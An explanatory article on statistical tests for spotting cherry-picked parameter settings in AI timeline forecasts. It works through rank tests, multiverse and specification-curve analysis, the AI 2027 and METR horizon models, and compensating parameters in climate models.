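A reader who can run the model can estimate, instead of guessing, how small chi-squared tends to get when somebody searches 200 settings for the best fit. She can take one run, add random errors of the right size to create artificial measurements, search 200 settings for the closest match, and record the chi-squared, then repeat the process a few thousand times.

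### Ranking the published run

The rank test avoids counting degrees of freedom at all. It asks how the published run compares with what the authors' own stated distributions would produce:

1. Draw a setting at random from the stated distributions and run the model over the past dates. Repeat this, say, 10,000 times. If the authors say that some parameters are correlated, draw those together.
2. Score every run against the past data, using chi-squared or another measure of fit chosen in advance.
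3. Score the published run in the same way.
4. Calculate *p*, the share of random runs that fit at least as well as the published one.

If 100 of the 10,000 runs do as well as the published run, *p* is 0.01, with a sampling error of about 0.001. So 10,000 runs are enough unless the published run is extremely good.

Suppose the authors drew a single setting and published it. Its rank is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability density of *p* is 1 throughout. If they instead made *k* draws and published the best, the density is *k*(1−*p*)^(*k*−1). Any of the *k* runs could be the one with rank *p*, and each of the other *k*−1 would have to fit worse, which has probability 1−*p*. Dividing by the honest density of 1 gives the likelihood ratio:

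$$\text{likelihood ratio} = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, this is about 37. A reader who started with a 10% probability that the authors had searched (odds of 1 to 9) should now have a probability of about 80% (odds of 37 to 9).

The weak point of this calculation is *k*, which the reader usually doesn't know. The ratio changes a lot with it:

| Rank *p* | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
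|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.003 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 37 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 368 |

A rank of 0.01 is strong evidence against a search through 1,000 settings, because the best of 1,000 would normally do much better. The ratio of 37 for a search through 100 settings is close to the highest that this rank can give for a search of any size. For a small rank *p*, the highest ratio is about 0.37/*p*. A reader who thought searches through 10, 100 and 1,000 settings were equally likely would average the three ratios in the middle row and get about 15, which raises a 10% suspicion to 63%, rather than the 80% that a ratio of 37 gives.

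The test is much stronger if the authors published several runs and describe them as random draws. The ranks of twenty random runs should be scattered between 0 and 1, and the chance that all twenty fall in the better half is about one in a million. If the authors had instead picked the best 20 of 200 runs, all of them would fall in roughly the best tenth. This version of the test doesn't apply to curves chosen to represent percentiles or named scenarios, which were never meant to be random.

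All these calculations compare selection against a single random draw with no fitting. If the authors openly calibrated the published run, a rank near zero is what they said they were aiming for.

### Honest forecasts that fail the tests

Error bars that are too wide make any backcast appear to fit too closely. If the bars are twice the correct size, every chi-squared value is a quarter of what it should be. With correct bars, the 2.6 in the example would be 10.4, and about half of all unfitted backcasts with 11 points would do at least that well. Bars that are too narrow make the fit look worse, which can hide a parameter search. The rank test is less vulnerable, because doubling all the error bars divides every run's score by four and leaves the ranking unchanged.

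Time horizon estimates probably also share errors, because METR tests the models on largely the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be too easy, all the horizons will come out too long, and the trend will shift upward while keeping much of its shape. METR calculates its intervals by resampling tasks and groups of related tasks as well as individual attempts, so they show how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. The points may therefore lie much closer to a smooth curve than their error bars suggest, even if nobody has selected anything.

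Shared errors can make a close fit much more likely. Suppose that half the variance of each error is common to all 11 points. If the forecaster fitted no parameters, the chance of a chi-squared of 2.6 or less rises from 0.005 to about 0.03. If she adjusted the level of her curve, which can completely absorb the shared part of the error, the chance is about 0.12, compared with 0.01 for independent errors.

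A reader can correct for this if she knows how the errors move together. She collects the misses in a list **r** and the variances and covariances of the errors in a matrix **C**, and calculates

$$\chi^2 = \mathbf{r}^{\mathsf T} \mathbf{C}^{-1} \mathbf{r}$$

which reduces to the earlier formula when the errors are independent. With METR's raw data, it should be possible to estimate **C** by resampling the tasks for all the models at once. Without a correction like this, a low chi-squared against METR's published intervals is weak evidence of anything.

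The stated distributions can also mislead if the authors had already used the past data to write them. If they tried 100 versions of the parameter table, kept the one whose runs fitted best, and published a random run from it, that run's rank would be ordinary because the selection happened before the draw. Setting a growth rate from the historical trend creates the same problem for the test, though it may be entirely reasonable. The fit of the random runs offers a clue. Settings drawn from broad distributions chosen without the data should usually miss by considerably more than measurement error. If a typical draw scores no worse than about 11 on 11 points, the authors probably learned from those points when they set the distributions, or already knew a great deal.

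### When the published run is the central one

Many authors publish a run with each parameter set to its median or best guess, rather than a random draw. In the rank test, this run will tend to fit better than most random draws even if nobody looked at the past data, because a random draw usually has several parameters some way from their central values, and the errors add up.

The remedy is to find out how well an honest central setting would rank, by simulation:

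1. Draw a setting from the stated distributions and pretend that it is the truth.
2. Run the model under it and add measurement errors, including any shared ones, to create an artificial past.
3. Rank the central setting against random draws, using the artificial past as the data.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and see how often the central setting ranks as well as it did on the real data.

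This can matter a lot. In a typical simulation of an idealised model, with ten parameters that affect the fit equally and independently and no measurement error, an honest central setting fits better than about 93% of random draws. It ranks in the best 1% about 3.7% of the time, compared with 1% for a random draw. At *p* = 0.01, the density of ranks for honest settings is about five times what the simple formula assumes. The likelihood ratio for a best-of-100 search therefore drops from 37 to about 7.5, and the probability of such a search drops from 80% to about 45%.

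The simulation has to copy the procedure the authors describe. If they estimated their distributions from past data, the reader should re-estimate them from each artificial past before ranking the central setting. Calibrating to past data puts the central setting close to the best fit by construction, so that setting may beat every random draw. A reader using the simple test would then take disclosed calibration as near-certain proof of a search.

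The reader should simulate the dishonest version as carefully as the honest one. If she suspects that the authors tried 100 central settings and adjusted the table to suit the best one, she can do the same with each artificial past. The likelihood ratio is then the share of these simulations with a rank close to the observed one, divided by the same share in the honest simulations.

### A poor fit

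A mediocre backcast is evidence against selection on fit. If the published run ranks at 0.5, half of all random draws match the past at least as well, and the best of 100 draws would practically never do that badly. This only rules out a search that used a measure of fit similar to the reader's. Authors who judged the curves by eye, or cared only about the last two years, might have picked a run that scores badly over the whole period.

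A poor fit alone doesn't show whether a forecaster selected runs for their conclusion. If the predicted date has little to do with how well a run matches the past, a forecaster can discard every run that gives a late date, and the ranks of the rest will still be spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in an honest sample. To detect this selection, a reader has to look at the dates themselves and work out what dates the missing runs would have given.

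## Rebuilding the settings that were not shown

When authors publish only some of their runs, a reader can often work out roughly what the others would have looked like. She changes the authors' choices, reruns the model, and sees where the published date falls among the results. If the model is simple enough, she can rebuild it from the write-up and doesn't need the code. The procedure has five steps:

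1. Reproduce the published result. If this fails, later differences may only reflect a mistake in the rebuilt model.
2. List every choice that could affect the result. This includes the shape of the equation, the data, the target that counts as "arrival" and any parameter that the authors fixed at a single value.
3. Write down the defensible values for each choice, with a reason for each, before running anything.
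4. Run every combination, leaving out those that contradict themselves. If there are too many, run a random sample.
5. Put the results in order, mark the published one, and see which choices separate the early dates from the late ones.

Psychologists and statisticians developed this procedure for experiments and surveys, so using it on AI forecasts is a step beyond what they tested.

### Running every defensible analysis

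*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the term "multiverse analysis" for trying every reasonable way of preparing the data and showing all the results. Its example was a study of 275 women by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which had reported that, when fertile, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

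To get that result, the original team had to make five choices, and Steegen et al. counted the reasonable options for each. The choices were which days of the cycle counted as fertile (5 options), how to predict the next cycle (2), whether a woman who was dating counted as single (3), whether to exclude women for irregular cycles (3), and whether to exclude them for uncertain dates (2). These options make 180 combinations. Steegen et al. dropped the 60 that were inconsistent and ran the other 120, of which only seven gave a significant result.

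The same exercise can show which choice a disagreement depends on. In a second study, the original team had found a similar pattern for social and political attitudes. Steegen et al. ran 210 combinations and found that the result depended mostly on how they classified women who were dating. It was almost always significant if these women counted as single, and not significant if they counted as in a relationship. A critic of that finding should therefore argue about the classification and can largely ignore the exclusion rules.

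Steegen et al. say that a multiverse analysis is not a formal test for selective reporting. The original result on religiosity was in the most favourable 6% of the alternatives, which looks bad, but the published p-value would be 0.012 whether the team ran one analysis or all 120.

### Testing the whole curve

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) include an analysis, or specification, if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't merely duplicate another. They plot the estimates from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. They also add a significance test that covers all the analyses together.

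"Specification Curve Analysis" retested a well-known claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. It combined five kinds of choice, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure femininity, into 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

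It is hard to judge whether 37 significant specifications out of 1,728 is a lot, because the specifications all analyse much the same storms and tend to reach significance together. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore reassigned the names to the storms at random, so that any link between names and deaths was pure chance, and ran every specification on the shuffled data. They did this 500 times. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the shuffles. This gives the whole curve a p-value of 0.85, meaning the real data looked like data with no effect.

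The test can also support a finding. In a field experiment on hiring, applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls from employers, and the difference was significant in 85 of 90 specifications. Fewer than one in 500 shuffled datasets produced that many significant results.

The plot is easy to apply to a forecast, but the test is not, because it requires shuffling some variable in a way that would make the claim false. A reader could shuffle the release dates of AI systems, but that would only test whether AI has improved at all, which nobody disputes. She can therefore see where the published result falls among the alternatives, but she has no p-value for it.

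### A trend that speeds up

The AI 2027 timelines model suits this exercise because much of its forecast depends on one short formula. The model assigns about 40% probability to a trend in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecast describes this rule in words, and a computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked out the equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

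Call the time for the first doubling *T*₀ and the fractional reduction α. The second doubling takes *T*₀(1−α), the third takes *T*₀(1−α)², and so on. Adding up *n* of them gives

$$t = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

The horizon after *n* doublings is *H*₀ × 2ⁿ, where *H*₀ is the starting horizon. Solving the first equation for *n* and substituting gives

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

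If α is zero, every doubling takes the same time and the trend is an ordinary exponential.

AI 2027 started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a central value of 4.5 months for *T*₀. Ten doublings turn 15 minutes into 256 hours, or about a month and a half of work. The ten doublings take 45 months if α is 0, 29.3 months if it is 0.10, and 24.1 months if it is 0.15.

It is hard to know what α should be. The authors' reasons for 10% included a guess that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. Each of these steps is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the numbers agree. But if the second step were 1.5 times as easy, α would be about 0.065, and if it were three times as easy, α would be about 0.17. Few people could say with confidence which of these is right. The original simulation nevertheless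 used 0.10 in every accelerating run, so none of this doubt appeared in its uncertainty range. (A later version varied it.)

A similar parameter also has a large effect in the group's later AI Futures timelines model. In January 2026 METR pointed out that it can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

The formula also has a peculiar feature. The exponent is negative, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero, which happens at

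$$t = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}$$

With *T*₀ at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months if α is 0.10 and after 30 months if it is 0.15. The starting horizon doesn't appear in this expression, so the curve reaches infinity on the same day whether AI systems can now do an hour's work or a millisecond's.

According to titotal, a Reddit user called mambo-12345 changed the starting horizon in the AI 2027 simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. So little changed because, in the formula with α at 0.10, the roughly 36 extra doublings delay the 256-hour horizon by only about 15 months, from 29 to 45. With α at 0, they would delay it by more than 13 years.

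This doesn't prove the curve wrong, and titotal accepts that it might be a fair approximation over a short period. METR thinks there is a good argument that growth must eventually speed up, because human-level AI would have an infinite horizon. titotal replies that even a thousand-year horizon would be an extraordinary ability, and that nothing requires the horizon to become infinite. Under METR's definition, the horizon also stays finite as long as AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. The test does show that the predicted date depends mainly on *T*₀ and α, so those are the values to vary when checking the forecast.

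A small multiverse analysis of this trend varies three settings. α is 0, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. The first doubling takes either 4.5 months or 7 months, as in METR's long-run trend. The target is either 256 hours (1.5 months of work) or about 20,000 hours (10 years of work), which are the horizons the model's two main forecasters give for a superhuman coder. The table shows how many months each combination takes to reach the target.

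| α | *T*₀ = 4.5, target 256 hours | *T*₀ = 4.5, target 20,000 hours | *T*₀ = 7, target 256 hours | *T*₀ = 7, target 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 73 | 70 | 114 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 51 | 56 | 79 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 37 | 46 | 57 |
| 0.15 | 24 | 28 | 37 | 43 |

The results range from two to nine and a half years. One forecaster's central values (α = 0.10, *T*₀ = 4.5 months and the lower target) give 29 months, the third earliest of the 16 results. These results are not AI 2027's published dates, because the full model draws its parameters at random and adds further steps, including a speed-up from AI doing research.

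The table also shows why changing one setting at a time isn't enough. With *T*₀ at 4.5 months, the higher target adds only 4 months when α is 0.15, but 28 months when α is 0. A reader who saw only the first result might conclude that the target hardly matters.

### Different futures with the same past

Checking alternatives against past data can rule out few of them. titotal illustrates this with two curves fitted to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. One is the accelerating formula above, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and α at 8.4%. The other, which he calls "quadexp", speeds up more gradually. The two fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first predicts an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

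This isn't surprising with 11 data points, but it means a forecaster could choose whichever of the two curves gave the date she wanted, and no test of fit, including the chi-squared test, would reveal it.

titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they would reach the two forecasters' targets:

| Curve | Story | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
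| Hyperexponential | Recent fast growth continues, and each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 | Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues at a constant rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth speeds up gradually, as in the whole record | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR | The long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
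| Last gasp | Growth stalls, with the horizon levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The six don't fit the data equally well. Some need a justification for ignoring the older data points, and titotal doesn't endorse any of them or consider them equally likely. The comparison shows how much the forecast date can change under assumptions that someone might sincerely hold, but it isn't a probability distribution over dates.

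Another year of measurements hasn't settled which curve the trend follows. On METR's data up to December 2025, a constant exponential, two kinds of accelerating curve and a curve that levels off all fit about equally well. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the other three eventually do. Including older AI models doesn't show which curve is right either, because the trend bends in 2024 and no smooth curve fits it well.

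### Choices inside the data

The data points in a trend also depend on choices. In a March 2026 note, METR found that different reasonable success curves gave 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that varied by a factor of about 1.5. The note is close to a multiverse analysis of a single measurement.

METR's standard S-shaped curve assumes that AI systems almost never fail very short tasks, but they sometimes do, and each such failure flattens the whole curve. To show the size of this effect, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This gave the system a strictly better record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

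Task lengths are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Many tasks have no successful human attempt, and for these METR relies on estimates, 80% of which fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data are usually due partly to chance.

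To estimate the effect of noise, METR added more of it, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 should be 25% to 40% lower under the standard curve, though METR warns that the method is very uncertain. A cruder correction, which capped all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%. Changing the weights on groups of similar tasks, or dropping the shortest tasks, changed horizons by less than 10%.

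METR also corrected for noise and left out the public tasks at the same time. With both changes, four different success curves gave 50% horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, less than half the published 12 hours. Most of the alternatives METR tried still fell within the published confidence interval, which is very wide. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these analysis choices.

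So the published 12 hours lies near the top of METR's own alternatives, but two facts are evidence against METR having picked the method to make AI look capable. METR introduced its standard curve in 2025, before Opus 4.6 existed, and the same curve tends to make the 80% horizon too low.

Choices like these may affect a forecast less than the shape of the trend does. Cutting the current horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 9 minutes removes 1.2 doublings, which delays every later date by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. The delay could be longer, because the corrections would also slow the trend by lowering recent horizons more than older ones.

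### Multiplying probabilities

A risk estimate that multiplies several probabilities is the easiest kind of model to rebuild. With six steps, the result is 1.6% if each step has a probability of 0.5 and 26% if each has a probability of 0.8, a 17-fold difference. Few readers would find either 0.5 or 0.8 absurd for a single step in an unprecedented chain of events.

With no backcast to examine, a reader can only look for selection on the conclusion.

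The 2022 estimate of risk from power-seeking AI is a convenient test case. Raising all six of its factors by ten percentage points gave 13%, and lowering them all by ten points gave 1.6%. If each factor can instead be raised, lowered or left at its published value independently, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, with results between those extremes. The published 5% lies near the middle, and only 11 combinations reach 10%.

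The author's later figure of above 10% would be in the top 2% of this grid, though he announced the change. It ranks that high because most combinations in the grid mix high and low factors, whereas someone who becomes more worried about AI may raise nearly all the factors together.

The list of choices is longer for the 2025 model of AI-assisted cyberattacks by Murray and colleagues. Its four factors are distributions rather than single numbers, so a reader also has to ask how the authors summarised the result and whether they used estimates from human experts or from language models, which gave a lower total risk.

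The choice between a mean and a median can matter a great deal. Suppose that each of the four factors has a skewed (lognormal) distribution whose 80% range spans a factor of ten. The mean of each factor is then about 1.5 times its median. If the factors are independent, the mean of the product is about five times its median, because 1.5⁴ is roughly 5. A forecaster could report "expected damage" or "typical damage" from exactly the same runs, and the first would be five times as large. (One of the factors is a probability, which can't exceed 1, so the real difference would be somewhat smaller.)

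The number of steps also belongs on the list. If each step has a probability of 0.8, the combined probability is 26% for six steps and 11% for ten. Dividing a scenario into more steps should raise the probability of each one, since each covers less, but people who estimate the steps separately may not raise their estimates enough.

### What an extreme position shows

If the published result is at one end of the range of alternatives, it depends on at least one choice that could have gone differently. Sorting the results usually shows which choice, and the reader can then check whether the authors defended it, but she still won't know whether they ran the other settings.

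An outside check of a model built by the research institute Epoch gives an example with an innocent explanation. The model, published in 2023, estimates when AI will transform society, based on how much computing power a system needs to write scientific text that people can't tell from a human's. Its median date was 2033. In 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* varied two uncertain parameters using the model's interactive version.

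One parameter is how much more text human judges need than perfect judges to spot the difference. Epoch's 80% range was 6.6 to 433 times as much. A range of 5 to 100 moved the median to 2039, and a range of 2 to 5 moved it to 2076. The other parameter is how much text the AI must produce without the judges detecting it. Raising this tenfold, from about one scientific paper to ten, moved the median to 2057. Changes in the opposite direction moved the median much less, and the earliest median the group could get was 2025.

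The published date was therefore near the early end of the alternatives. The model ruled out scenarios in which existing systems would already have been powerful enough, and this rule limited how much earlier the date could be. The early date therefore does not by itself show that the settings were selected for a dramatic conclusion. Epoch disclosed the rule and let users switch it off.

The example also shows why the first step is to reproduce the published number. When Convergence Analysis ran Epoch's code instead of the interactive version, the median was 2054, apparently because the two used different parameter values. A critic who started from the code could have mistaken 2033 for an outlier because she was running a different version of the model.

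Counting choices can mislead in a similar way. If a forecaster tossed a coin for each of six choices, the chance that all six would move the date earlier is 1 in 64. But someone who believes progress is fast will honestly favor an earlier date on most of them. Inconsistent reasons are better evidence of selection. Suppose she excludes data from before 2024 when she estimates the growth rate, saying they are out of date, but includes them when she shows how well her curve fits. A belief in fast progress doesn't explain that inconsistency, though it could still be an oversight.

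The critic also chooses settings, and that choice can make a forecast look extreme or ordinary. In the 16-setting table, the 29-month forecast was the third earliest. The 7-month doubling time in that table comes from METR's long-run trend, but AI 2027 also cites METR's finding of about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025. If the critic replaces 7 with 3.5 and keeps everything else, the same forecast becomes the eighth earliest, in the middle of the table.

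This is also why "third of 16" isn't a probability. The rank test worked because the authors had stated how likely each value was. A grid gives every combination equal weight, however implausible, so adding three more slow settings would make any early forecast look more extreme.

After the hurricane paper was published, four critical letters in the same journal each proposed a different analysis in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that the journal could have printed nearly 1,700 such letters, and 37 more in which the effect survived. The full curve supported the critics, but a reader couldn't have learned that from four selected analyses.

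Steegen et al. reduced the problem by taking their options, where possible, from papers that Durante and her collaborators had already published. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) warns that an analyst can still add or omit options selectively, and proposes that a larger group contribute to the list. A small version of this for an AI forecast would be to ask one person who expects early dates and another who expects late ones to write separate lists before anyone runs the model, then report where the published result falls among the results from each list.

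## Comparing many forecasts and successive versions

A forecaster who sets a high bar for "arrival" and also expects fast progress may have good reasons for both, and a reader can't show otherwise from her forecast alone. But if, among twenty forecasts, the ones with the highest bars also assume the fastest progress, so that the dates fall close together, chance is a poor explanation. Parameters whose effects on the result cancel like this are called compensating parameters, and they show up only as a correlation across a group of forecasts. Climate scientists found an example in 2007 and then disagreed about how much it mattered.

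### Climate models that agreed too well

The warming a climate model produces depends largely on two quantities, radiative forcing and climate sensitivity. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases, volcanic dust and other influences cause. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. A model with high sensitivity and weak forcing can produce the same warming as one with low sensitivity and strong forcing.

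In *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (2007), Kiehl compared a wide range of models that simulated the twentieth century. The total forcing from human activity differed by a factor of two between models and was lower in the more sensitive ones. Much of the difference came from aerosols, fine particles such as sulphates that mostly cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and changing clouds. The aerosol forcings covered a threefold range, and modellers could use such different values because nobody knew the right one. *Climate simulations for 1880-2003 with GISS modelE* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2007) put the uncertainty in greenhouse-gas forcing at about 15% and listed aerosols and their effects on clouds as the greatest uncertainty in the forcings.

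Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, found the same pattern in a newer set of 23 models. The correlation between sensitivity and forcing was about −0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The models also matched the observed warming better than the uncertainty in their inputs would suggest. A simple energy balance shows what a match requires:

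$$F = Q + \frac{T}{S}$$

Here *F* is the total forcing, *Q* is the heat flowing into the ocean (about 0.7 watts per square metre), *T* is the observed warming (0.7°C), and *S* is the sensitivity in degrees per watt per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. A model that warms by 2°C per doubling therefore needs a forcing of about 2.0 watts per square metre to match the observed warming, while one that warms by 4.5°C needs only about 1.3.

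Knutti thought the correlation was unlikely to have arisen by chance. He found it plausible that modellers had decided which forcing data to use, and which uncertain effects to include, partly by checking the results against the temperature record. Only 7 of the 23 models included the first of two ways in which aerosols affect clouds, and only 5 included the second. The compensation appeared in the forcing, where modellers had these choices. He found no correlation between sensitivity and the rate at which the models' oceans took up heat, neither of which modellers can easily tune.

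To see how much this mattered, he ran a simpler climate model many times, with sensitivities from 1 to 7°C and a range of aerosol forcings. He then picked sets of runs that resembled the real models in their averages and spreads but had different correlations between sensitivity and forcing. With a correlation of −0.5, the range of simulated warming was about 20% narrower than with no correlation, and the average barely changed. With −0.8, the range for the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries shrank by more than half. By 2100 the effect was small, because greenhouse gases far outweigh aerosols by then.

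### Fitting the models to the record

Schwartz and colleagues, whom Knutti quotes, took the correlation as a warning. They wrote that the narrow range of modelled temperatures gave "a false sense of the certainty that has been achieved".

Knutti replied that such a correlation is natural if one reads the models as conditioned on observations. Suppose a researcher makes independent guesses at two numbers and then discards every pair that doesn't add up to roughly 10. Among the surviving pairs, a high first number goes with a low second one, even though she never linked them. Modellers know how much the Earth has warmed, and Knutti accepted that this knowledge may influence their choices, consciously or not. He concluded that the match with past temperatures should count as a constraint on the parameters and no longer as an independent check on the finished model. (The evidence that people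 caused the warming doesn't depend on this match. It comes from the pattern of warming across places and times.)

His reply is persuasive about the models, but he concedes that the famous graph of simulated and observed temperatures is not a series of successful predictions. Knutti also warned against treating the models as a proper probability distribution, because they share biases and probably don't cover the full range of uncertainty.

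Later work on the same generation of models found a weaker correlation. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, split the warming in 11 models into the parts due to forcing, feedbacks and heat storage. After leaving out one model with unusually strong heat storage, they found a correlation of −0.30 between the forcing part and a short-term measure of sensitivity. With ten models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 40% of the time. Their result can't show whether modellers kept making such choices in later generations of models.

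The compensation was also far from perfect. One of the more sensitive models simulated the least warming over the century, 0.43°C, and a model of low to middling sensitivity simulated the most, 0.87°C. Observed warming was 0.67°C.

Crook and Forster also found, more usefully for a reader of forecasts, that how well a model reproduced the twentieth century had no relation to how much warming it predicted for the twenty-first. The more sensitive models warmed more in the twenty-first century but not in the twentieth, so models that agreed about the past diverged later. They concluded that a good match to the past mainly showed how well modellers had tuned the model to the record, given the forcings they had included.

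### Compensating parameters in AI forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a study like Kiehl's for AI forecasts, so what follows carries the method over by inference. Forecasts based on the time horizon have an obvious pair of parameters to examine, the doubling time and the horizon that an AI system needs for some job. Raising either one delays the date. Suppose that the 80% horizon is now one hour and doubles at a constant rate. Two forecasters can disagree about both parameters and still publish the same date:

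| Doubling time | Required horizon | Doublings needed | Months to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (forecaster A) | 2,000 hours, or a year of work | 11 | 44 |
| 5.5 months (forecaster B) | 256 hours, or 1.5 months of work | 8 | 44 |
| 4 months (A's value) | 256 hours (B's value) | 8 | 32 |
| 5.5 months (B's value) | 2,000 hours (A's value) | 11 | 60 |

The last two rows swap the forecasters' values. The dates in those rows are 28 months apart, which reflects the forecasters' disagreement more fairly than the identical dates in the first two rows.

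Forecasts based on computing power have a similar pair of parameters, the computation needed to train the system and the rate of algorithmic progress, which reduces that amount each year. Over ten years, training efficiency that triples every year reduces the required computation about 4,000 times as much as efficiency that grows 30% a year. A forecaster who switched from the lower rate to the higher one could keep the same date, ten years out, by also raising her initial estimate of the required computation about 4,000-fold. These two parameters offset each other when they are positively correlated, whereas doubling time and required horizon do so when they are negatively correlated.

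A reader could test a collection of forecasts as follows:

1. Collect forecasts of the same event whose authors state their parameters, and convert these to common units. A 50% horizon and an 80% horizon can't share a column.
2. Choose the parameters that move the date most, using the authors' sensitivity analysis if there is one.
3. For each pair, write down which sign of correlation would make the dates converge, before calculating anything.
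4. Merge forecasts that share an author or took their values from one another.
5. Calculate the correlation, using logarithms for quantities that vary by large factors.
6. Shuffle one parameter among the forecasts many times and recalculate the dates. If the published dates are closer together than almost all the shuffled ones, the parameters compensate.

In the simplest case, two parameters contribute equally to the spread of forecast dates. If their correlation is ρ, the spread is √(1+ρ) times as wide as it would be if they were independent. A correlation of −0.5 narrows it by 29% and one of −0.8 by 55%, roughly in line with Knutti's simulation.

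The main obstacle is the number of forecasts. To reach significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test, a correlation has to be at least this strong:

| Independent forecasts | Weakest significant correlation (either sign) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

An observed correlation of −0.5 is statistically significant in a two-sided test only with at least 16 independent forecasts, or 12 in a one-sided test if the reader fixed the expected sign in advance. If the true correlation is −0.5, 16 forecasts would give a significant two-sided result only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 29 forecasts.

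It would be hard to find 16 independent AI forecasts. For METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa simplified the AI Futures model from 33 parameters to 8 and got broadly similar dates. He concluded that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. That is reasonable as a claim about the equations, but he describes his parameter values as educated guesses "from other AI timelines models and asking around", so the two forecasts are not fully independent. Sixteen published forecasts from four teams that each reuse their own numbers may amount to only four independent forecasts, and with four even a correlation of −0.9 isn't statistically significant.

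Kwa's sensitivity analysis also shows how to choose the columns of the table. The two parameters that delayed the date most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate a given further share of research. The other parameters had modest effects, so correlations among them would explain little about why dates agree.

Knutti's defence applies to only some of the correlations a reader might find. The modellers he defended could condition on an existing temperature record. A forecaster can likewise choose a starting horizon and a growth rate that jointly fit METR's measurements, and this calibration would produce a correlation across forecasts. But nobody has yet measured what horizon a system would need to replace programmers. If doubling time and required horizon offset each other across many forecasts, the forecasters were probably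 conditioning on a belief about the date itself. This can be honest, but the agreement between the dates then adds little to whatever supported that belief.

The opposite correlation can also arise honestly. People impressed by current systems may choose both a short doubling time and a low requirement, while sceptics choose high values for both. Their dates then spread out more than they would if the choices were unrelated, which can hide cases where a forecaster adjusted one input to offset another.

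### The claim that AI is always 30 years away

A reader can also compare the predicted dates alone. The best-known claim about these dates is Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, which holds that any AI forecast will put strong AI 30 years after the forecast was made. If that were true, forecasters would be basing their dates on something other than evidence, because evidence about a fixed event shouldn't push its predicted date back by a year every year.

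Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, used the law to criticize a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The report is usually called "biological anchors" because she based her estimates of the required computation on biological quantities such as the processing power of the human brain. These estimates ranged from 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, for what a brain does during childhood, to 10⁴¹, for all the brains in evolutionary history. She weighted six such estimates, projected how fast computation would become cheaper and more efficient, and got a median of 2052.

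Yudkowsky wrote his critique as a dialogue in which he and Open Philanthropy are characters. When Open Philanthropy mentions an estimate of algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let the model hit 30 years so exactly. This amounts to an accusation that the parameters were chosen to fit the conclusion, though not necessarily deliberately, since he calls the 30-year figure psychologically overdetermined. He also objected that the method would fail even with honest inputs, because researchers would reach AI by a route that the model didn't represent.

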